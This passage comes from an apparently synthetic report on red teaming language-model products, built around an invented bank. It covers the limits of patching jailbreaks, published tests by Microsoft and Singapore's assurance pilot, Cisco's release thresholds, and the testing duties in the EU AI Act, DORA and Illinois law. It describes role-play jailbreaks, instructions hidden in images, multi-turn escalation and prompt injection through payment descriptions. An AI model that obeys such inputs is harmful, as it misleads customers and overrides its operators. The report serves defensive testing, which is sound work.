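An organisation that finds a fault in its supplier's model should also report it to the supplier. If a bank blocks a prompt in its own guardrail without telling the supplier, the supplier's other customers remain exposed. Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which researchers told OpenAI about a method for extracting a model's training data. OpenAI fixed the weakness, but Google later released models that had the same one. Better coordination might have prevented that.

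### Why a repair to the model may leave part of the fault

A bank's assistant might recommend a share when asked to write a scene for a play. No button can prevent this, because the harm is in the text itself. Suppose a tester writes 50 versions of the request and 12 of them produce a recommendation. The bank then rewrites the system prompt and adds a guardrail. The original wording now fails in all 50 tries, but 3 of 50 new versions still succeed.

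The repair has made the forbidden reply less likely but not impossible. Training and instructions change the probabilities of the model's next words, most reliably for requests like those the developers had in mind. Even for the original wording, the success rate could still be nearly 6 per cent after 50 refusals. For the new versions, the rate has fallen from 24 to 6 per cent, so an attacker who writes his own version would need about 17 tries on average instead of about four.

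Bullwinkel and colleagues consider this kind of gain the realistic aim of security work, because it can make an attack cost more than it is worth. They cite theoretical work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. That prompt might be longer than a product accepts, so the theorem does not prove that an attacker could elicit a given output from a bank's assistant. The practical evidence from adaptive attacks is more worrying.

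Ordinary software also has a few faults of this kind. Sinha and colleagues cite Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors that engineers consider unpatchable in general. The industry blocks particular attacks and adds other layers of protection. Sinha and colleagues recommend recording an unpatchable AI weakness as a class, with each working attack as a separate entry under it. In the bank's register, "role play produces investment advice" would stay open after the play prompt stopped working. The bank could then decide whether 3 in 50 is tolerable, limit how often one account can retry, or stop the assistant from discussing shares at all.

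Repairs can also cause new faults. After the change to the assistant's prompt, for example, a customer who asks what a share is might get a refusal. Bullwinkel and colleagues favour repeated rounds of attack and repair partly because a repair may introduce new risks. Microsoft trained its Phi-3 models through several such rounds.

### What Microsoft and the model developers test

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. In 2021 it worked mainly on application security. As the company built products on language models, the team increasingly tested for harmful content too, and it built PyRIT because testing everything by hand was no longer practical.

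The published cases use different methods. The video application described earlier received a conventional security test. Microsoft's staff manually tested a model that reads images and found that it usually refused illegal requests in text but often complied when the same instructions appeared in a picture. To look for gender bias in an image generator, they sent prompts that did not specify anyone's gender, 50 times each, and labelled the pictures themselves. They also held multi-turn conversations while posing as users who were grieving, seeking mental-health advice or expressing an intention to harm themselves. Microsoft was still working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to write guidelines for judging those conversations.

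Other Microsoft teams run the standard safety benchmarks. Bullwinkel and colleagues want to keep that work separate from their own because a benchmark measures known harms on a fixed set of examples, whereas their team looks for harms that nobody has defined yet. They also report that simple handwritten attacks often work as well as gradient-based ones. This finding is useful to a bank with a limited budget, but they don't say how many faults each method found, so their paper doesn't show which gives the best value.

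Model developers concentrate on the model layer. OpenAI attacked GPT-5.6 with its trained attacker, GPT-Red, and separately tested long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.8 with Petri, and its 2026 system card discusses whether the model recognised that it was being tested. Conley and Chang credit Anthropic with also publishing Risk Reports, but note that these concentrate on catastrophic capabilities and don't give attack success rates for single prompts and conversations. The bank can use the developers' results to help choose a model, but it has to test the rest itself, including whether its email tool accepts a stranger's address.

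### What deployers tested in Singapore

The best public record of deployers' tests comes from a pilot that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and its subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, started in February 2025. The pilot paired 17 organisations that had built applications on language models with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), each application had to be in use or intended for use, and an outside firm had to test the application as well as the model.

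Fifteen of the 17 organisations named inaccurate or incomplete answers as a priority risk, while only three named security. The lower priority given to security is partly justified, because 12 of the applications served the organisations' own staff, and 12 had a person check the output. Most testers used a few hundred test cases, and many projects took 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks. Thirteen of the 17 organisations had trouble finding or creating suitable test data.

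The most relevant example of combined testing is that of AskMax, Changi Airport's public chatbot. The French company PRISM Eval sent it about 27,000 automated hostile prompts in six categories of harm, refining them in response to the chatbot's answers. A judge model scored each reply from −2, a complete refusal, to +4, detailed harmful help. Only scores of 3 or more counted as successful attacks, so a partly helpful reply could pass. The team measured a baseline, made improvements and tested again. PRISM Eval and the airport's staff each spent about 50 hours on the work, and the chatbot's developer spent about a week.

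A second company, Guardrails AI, simulated about 100 conversations with ordinary travellers on each topic. Three automated judges checked for false claims, toxic language and unnecessary refusals, and they needed three or four rounds of adjustment before their verdicts matched what the airport wanted. The company generated the conversations in advance and replayed them, which suggests that the simulated travellers could not react to the chatbot's answers. The case study doesn't give the length of the conversations or describe a penetration test.

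PRISM Eval reported the average number of steps it needed to get an unwanted reply from the chatbot. This number roughly measures an attacker's effort, so it is useful for comparing the chatbot before and after a repair. But AI Verify Foundation notes that there is no accepted threshold for a "sufficiently robust" public chatbot, so the airport had to judge the result against its own expectations, as would the bank.

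The Singaporean bank UOB had a narrower test done on an internal chatbot that answers staff questions about companies' public documents. The accounting firm PwC checked whether the chatbot's answers were accurate, complete and consistent when questions were repeated. AI Verify Foundation's *Internal GenAI Chatbot* (2025) reports that PwC spent about 520 hours and UOB 80, while the invented bank's whole annual plan comes to about 2,000. PwC couldn't use the real prompts for confidentiality reasons, and staff had to enter the questions by hand in a sandbox because other systems shared the same infrastructure. The results were therefore only an indirect measure of how the deployed chatbot performed. An outside tester at the invented bank could easily face the same restrictions, so the bank should agree on access before it signs the contract.

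Other pairs chose methods to suit their product. AI Verify Foundation's *StanChart X PwC Solutions* (2025) describes how PwC tested Standard Chartered's tool for drafting emails to wealthy clients, using invented client profiles and unusual but harmless cases. In AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025), the testing firm AIDX attacked a Malaysian customer-service chatbot with ten methods, starting from prompts about local religious, racial and cultural matters. People reviewed only the replies that an automated score marked as high-risk, so they would not see harmful replies that the score missed. Those replies are likely to be the ones that depend on local knowledge.

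At Changi General Hospital, the testers also checked the intermediate steps of the application, which summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up. They compared the facts the model extracted with an expert's list, then used a short program to check the recommendation against the medical guideline's decision tree. If the recommendation was wrong, they could see whether the error arose in extracting the facts or in applying the guideline. The invented bank could separate retrieval errors from bad advice in the same way.

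The pilot can't show how safe any of these products were, because the organisers deliberately did not ask for the test results. The main report also contains a statistical error that could mislead a buyer. In a guest article there, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI writes that it takes about 10,000 prompts to catch, with 99.99 per cent confidence, a failure that occurs 0.01 per cent of the time. If the prompts are independent, 10,000 would give only a 63 per cent chance of seeing such a failure, and 99.99 per cent confidence would take about 92,000. He is right that blind brute-force testing is impractical, and the corrected figure strengthens his argument.

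The programme has continued as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened in July 2025, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). AI Verify Foundation's *Making AI Assurance Work in the Real World* lists later pairings, including a public chatbot from the FairPrice Group and AI agents at a property company.

### Cisco's three release rules

Conley and Chang propose rules that would turn test results into release decisions:

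1. Publish the attack success rate for each of the five families of multi-turn strategy with every model release.
2. Hold a release for review if the success rate rises by more than 3 percentage points for any of the three most successful kinds of attack prompt or the three most vulnerable types of content.
3. Review any model by hand if its single-prompt and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points.

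The first rule is sensible, since a model can resist gradual escalation and still fail against role play, but it needs larger samples than Cisco's. Each model faced about 466 multi-turn attacks, or roughly 90 per family. At a success rate of 25 per cent, the margin of error is about 9 points even if the attacks are independent, so small changes between releases would be indistinguishable from chance.

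Conley and Chang chose the second rule's threshold of 3 points to exceed the largest margin of error on any model's single-prompt rate, which was 2.11 points. The margin on the difference between two releases is about 2.98 points, so 3 is just enough when all 2,006 prompts are used. The rule, however, applies to small subsets of those prompts. With 100 prompts and an unchanged true rate of 30 per cent, the measured rate would rise by more than 3 points about 29 per cent of the time by chance. Using the same prompts for both releases would make false alarms rarer, but with six subsets to check, an unchanged product could still easily fail.

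The same rule would pass a product that has always been bad. The most successful kind of prompt in the study worked 37.5 per cent of the time, and a release that stayed at that rate would not be flagged. The bank needs a maximum acceptable rate for each serious harm as well as a limit on how much that rate may rise.

Conley and Chang do not explain how they derived the 15-point threshold. It flags eight of their 15 models, and a threshold of 20 would flag six. One of the eight is Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate of the 15 but a single-prompt rate of 34.05 per cent. That single-prompt rate alone would justify a review. A model that failed 60 per cent of both tests would have a gap of zero, so the rule would not flag it. The rule also does not flag Claude Opus 4.5, whose multi-turn rate was five times its single-prompt rate, because the gap was only 9 points.

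A large gap is therefore a poor measure of danger, but it still suggests that one kind of test can't replace the other. The bank could use it to decide where to focus its next week of testing. The release decision should depend on the two rates themselves, measured on the bank's own product. Conley and Chang also advise buyers to ask suppliers for both rates or to commission independent multi-turn tests, and this advice doesn't depend on any threshold.

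### One team or two

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming should become a specialty within cyber red teaming. An attacker will use whichever weakness is easiest to exploit, so a team that tests only the model or only the software doesn't behave like a real attacker. A team also has to examine the whole system to discover whether components that are safe separately are unsafe together, or whether good controls make the system secure despite insecure parts.

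Sinha and colleagues also think it would be cheaper to extend the existing security field than to build a second one for AI. They point out that security teams already have rules of engagement, procedures for disclosing faults and well-maintained tools such as Metasploit, a widely used collection of exploits, while most open-source tools for attacking AI are research code that nobody maintains regularly. They add that the security field has already expanded to cover the internet, cloud computing and connected devices.

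Their paper also describes the opposing view, held by researchers who think AI systems differ in kind from software. These researchers want separate centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI faults, and separate reward programmes with their own rules. They fear that cybersecurity habits would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that the vulnerabilities don't differ in kind even if the systems do, because attackers ignore the distinction.

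That reply is convincing for prompt injections such as EchoLeak, which needed faults in both the model and the software, but it assumes an attacker. When the assistant gradually talks the customer into paying her rent from an overdraft, nobody is looking for the easiest weakness, and skill at imitating intruders does little to help testers find the problem. The psychologists or sociologists whom Sinha and colleagues would bring in could help, but a team whose main task is to imitate attackers could easily give their work the lowest priority when time runs short.

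Microsoft's experience suggests that a merged team can avoid this problem. Its AI red team grew out of existing security work and now poses as distressed users as well as criminals. But the experience of one very large company is limited evidence, and a bank would struggle to hire people with all those skills.

For the invented bank, I would have the security and debt-support teams plan together but keep their specialists separate. The teams would write one threat model and record their findings in one register. Once a year they would run a joint exercise on prompt injection. The penetration tester would map the tools, the red team would write the payment descriptions, and a debt adviser would read what the assistant then tells the customer. The head of debt support should be able to stop a release on the same terms as the head of security.

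## What laws and standards require

Suppose the invented bank also serves customers in Ireland through a subsidiary there, which brings it under EU law. Of the tests it plans, only the penetration tests are clearly required by law, and that requirement comes from financial regulation rather than AI law. The bank could drop all the hostile prompts and long conversations from its test plan without clearly breaking any of the testing rules described here. The binding rules on adversarial testing apply to the companies that develop the largest models.

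### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed product rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that decide university admissions or assess creditworthiness. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, the Act applies to providers that put AI systems into service in the EU, wherever those providers are based. The bank's assistant answers questions and opens disputes, so it is probably not high-risk, but that would change if the bank let it assess loan applications.

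The European Commission's *Article 15* sets the main technical requirement. High-risk systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and must resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. Prompt injection is not listed by name, but it fits the description of inputs designed to make the model err. Article 15 does not name penetration testing, red teaming or any other test.

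The EU AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have set in advance and that suit the system's purpose (European Commission, *Article 9*). A provider could therefore choose, for example, an attack success rate below 2 per cent on single prompts. Article 8 limits that choice somewhat by tying compliance to the "generally acknowledged state of the art" (Eduverse, *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*). The Act's annex on technical documentation requires test logs and signed, dated test reports as evidence. *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, also includes reports of robustness tests under difficult conditions, but the checklist isn't law.

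Two parts of Article 15 could support long-conversation testing. One requires resilience to errors from a system's interaction with people. The other concerns systems that continue to learn after release, whose biased outputs may influence their later inputs. The bank assistant's false note about a £60 refund caused a similar loop, but it is unclear whether saving notes counts as learning when the model's weights stay the same. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) tries to connect the article's legal terms to machine-learning research, a step a provider would have to take before choosing a test.

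None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The regulation's preamble attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

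Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. A lender that launched a credit assistant in November 2027 could therefore avoid the requirements for some time. It is unclear whether replacing the underlying model would count as a significant design change, but it probably should, because a new model can invalidate most of the earlier test results.

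A provider may also be able to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 by complying with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. SpringLex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024) reproduces a rule from that Act under which high-risk products that meet its essential security requirements also count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The provider must still meet the accuracy and robustness requirements separately.

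The Omnibus also sets an earlier deadline, which gives some providers a strong reason to test for jailbreaks. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers general-purpose generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. According to the preamble, safeguards must "demonstrably" prevent or sufficiently reduce the output, even when users try to bypass them in foreseeable ways. Providers would find that hard to demonstrate without attacking the system. The preamble also allows red teaming to check compliance with the ban on child abuse material, but only where national law provides a defence for such testing, so testers need legal advice before they start.

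### Developers of the largest models

The Act's clearest requirement for adversarial testing applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, these developers must evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". This duty has applied since 2 August 2025 and covers the model supplied to the bank, but not the bank's search index, email tool or system prompt.

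The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show compliance another way. The code's safety and security chapter lists red teaming as one possible evaluation method, alongside benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Developers that follow the chapter report their results to the EU's AI Office and, with some exceptions, also use independent outside evaluators. The chapter covers large-scale risks such as weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, so a developer could follow it without testing for everyday errors such as bad advice about an overdraft.

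### Threat-led tests of financial firms

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. All but the smallest must test the computer systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. DORA lists penetration testing among the possible tests, along with vulnerability scans and source code reviews.

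Authorities also select some firms, generally the larger ones, that must undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. Specialists first study which criminals or states might attack the firm and how. A red team then imitates those attackers against the firm's live systems for at least twelve weeks, while only a small group of staff know about the test. Afterwards the red team and the defenders review the attack together, the firm writes a repair plan, and the authority confirms in writing that the test met the rules. The firm must also ensure that any outside technology supplier whose systems are in scope takes part.

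Such a test could reach the bank's assistant through its login, its payment tools or the shared search index. The red team might also plant instructions in a payment description if the research suggested that real criminals do so. DORA doesn't specifically require this, nor does it require the testers to pose as a care worker who can't pay her rent. The bank's British parent would face similar tests under CBEST, the Bank of England's threat-led scheme. Britain's Consumer Duty is more relevant to the care worker. It requires financial firms to avoid causing customers foreseeable harm and to monitor how customers fare, but it doesn't prescribe any test of a chatbot.

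### Illinois and independent audits

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires independent audits of "large frontier developers", meaning companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that the law isn't aimed at companies that only deploy AI tools, so it wouldn't cover the bank.

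The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. From January 2028, each large developer must publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks, and must hire an auditor every year. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls, a term the Act does not define (DLA Piper, 2026). The public receives a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

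The auditor checks compliance and doesn't have to attack the model. The developer must describe in its framework how it assesses dangerous capabilities and uses outside evaluators, but it chooses the tests. If it commits to adversarial conversations of fifty turns, the auditor can check whether they took place, but a developer that commits only to single prompts could pass the audit without testing any conversations. The audit is still useful because outsiders currently have little way of knowing whether a developer ran the tests it described.

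Unlike Illinois's law, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Illinois may accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own requirements, but only if the federal rule includes audits that are at least roughly as strict.

### Voluntary guidance from NIST, OWASP and ISO

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary and applies to any organisation that builds or uses AI. Its "Measure" function recommends evaluating and documenting a system's safety, security and resilience. The Generative AI Profile, which NIST added in 2024, recommends regular adversarial testing and red teaming against attacks such as prompt injection. It describes red teaming by members of the public, by experts, and by people working with AI systems. The last type covers much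 of what this report calls algorithmic red teaming.

NIST's Cyber AI Profile, which applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI, is still a draft. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025 and planned a fuller public draft for 2026. In autumn 2026, the project's web page, titled *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". The new name follows an executive order that, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026) describes the draft as a set of recommended considerations rather than specific requirements.

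Voluntary guidance can still matter in court. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* warns that regulators and plaintiffs could come to use the profile as a benchmark for reasonable care. After a breach, a bank might then have to explain why it ignored the profile, even though no law required the bank to follow it.

Other guidelines cover the safety of testing itself. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published ten voluntary practices for developers that train and evaluate highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend that people and AI systems attack the containment controls before developers rely on them, and that outside auditors assess those controls. They recommend using an AI attacker only where it couldn't harm critical systems by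 acting outside its instructions. The advice would also suit the bank's test copy, on a smaller scale.

OWASP's guides are more practical. Its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide*, from January 2025, covers the model, the application around it, the infrastructure and how the system behaves in use. Its *AI Testing Guide* contains individual tests. Neither is binding unless a contract or regulator requires it. The bank could write one into a supplier's contract, but it should still list the tests it wants.

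ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and auditors can certify an organisation against it. A certificate shows that the organisation has a management process, but does not show how often attacks on its products succeed. A separate document on red teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-7, was still in development in 2025. A buyer who sees a claim of compliance with it should ask for the edition and publication date.

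### Do the rules call for adversarial testing?

In their Cisco study of closed models, Conley and Chang claim that NIST's framework, the Cyber AI Profile and Article 15 of the AI Act call for adversarial and robustness testing but do not specify whether to use single prompts or conversations. The second part of this claim is well supported, since Articles 9, 15 and 55 of the Act set no number of turns. Salmani and Lewis also find that neither the Act nor the Code of Practice explicitly addresses the limits of single-turn testing.

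The first half of Cisco's statement is too strong for Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which requires a system to be resilient. The duty to test is in Article 9, which doesn't use the word "adversarial". Article 55 does require adversarial testing, but it applies to a much smaller group of companies. NIST's documents recommend such testing without requiring it, and one of them is still a draft. Cisco sells this kind of test, and its wording could lead an ordinary company to believe that the law requires one.

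The AI Act makes red teaming necessary only for the largest models, though Lempinen and colleagues write that the Act and a US executive order make it necessary for AI systems. The order they cite appears to be President Biden's from October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

### What a firm could leave out

The table is one reading of the rules' wording, which a regulator or court could interpret more strictly. It covers only the testing duties above.

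| Firm | Binding duty | What it could probably leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's Irish subsidiary, with its support assistant | DORA's security tests, plus a threat-led test if selected | Automated hostile prompts and all long conversations |
| A lender launching a credit assistant after 2 December 2027 | DORA's tests, plus tests before release against thresholds it sets | Long conversations, if it can justify relying on single prompts |
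| A developer of a model with systemic risk in the EU | State-of-the-art evaluation and documented adversarial testing | Tests of customers' finished products, and most conversations with ordinary users |
| A large frontier developer in Illinois from 2028 | A yearly audit against the Act and the developer's own framework | Any method that its framework neither promises nor needs in order to cover the required topics |

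The lender in the second row would take the largest legal risk. Suppose it sends 500 hostile prompts, each in a new conversation, and sets a limit of 2 per cent. It would have a metric, a threshold and a signed report, but a regulator could point to the large gaps between single-prompt and multi-turn results in Cisco's study and ask why single-prompt testing was appropriate for a product that holds conversations. As such findings accumulate, "state of the art" could come to include multi-turn testing without any change to the law.

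That argument doesn't apply to the bank's support assistant, which isn't high-risk. Its false promise of a refund could still lead to complaints, compensation and action by a financial regulator. Those consequences give the bank good reasons to test, but they come after a customer has lost money.

### The case for leaving methods unspecified

Lawmakers have good reasons not to name particular attacks. A law drafted in 2023 might have required Greedy Coordinate Gradient, then the best-known automated attack. Two years later, the attack rarely worked on GPT-OSS-20B in tests by Tan and colleagues. Such a law would make companies pay for a weak test whose results made their models look safer than they were. Developers could also train their models on any test whose content was fixed and public.

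Products differ too much for one test to suit them all. A companion app needs to be tested in conversations across many sessions, whereas a tool that sorts invoices may never hold a conversation and is more at risk from injected text. A rule that required fifty-turn test conversations for both would waste money on the invoice tool.

This flexibility lets a company choose the test it's most likely to pass. Technical standards could specify which tests to use and are easier to revise than a statute, but they can arrive late, as the Omnibus shows.

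DORA offers a better model. It specifies who must undergo a test, how often, on which systems and for how long, but not which exploits the red team should use. A rule for conversational products could work the same way. For example, it might require some test conversations to be as long as the longest 5 per cent of real ones and let the tester choose the attack. The required length would then rise as real conversations got longer.

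Requiring disclosure would be an easier first step. Article 15 already makes providers of high-risk systems declare their accuracy metrics in the instructions for use, but lets them choose the metrics. The EU could extend this to attack tests, requiring providers to state the number of turns, the number of tries and the judge's error rates. Salmani and Lewis similarly propose that any benchmark used for compliance should specify which real conditions of use it represents. Providers could still test only single prompts, but their customers and regulators would know they had done so.
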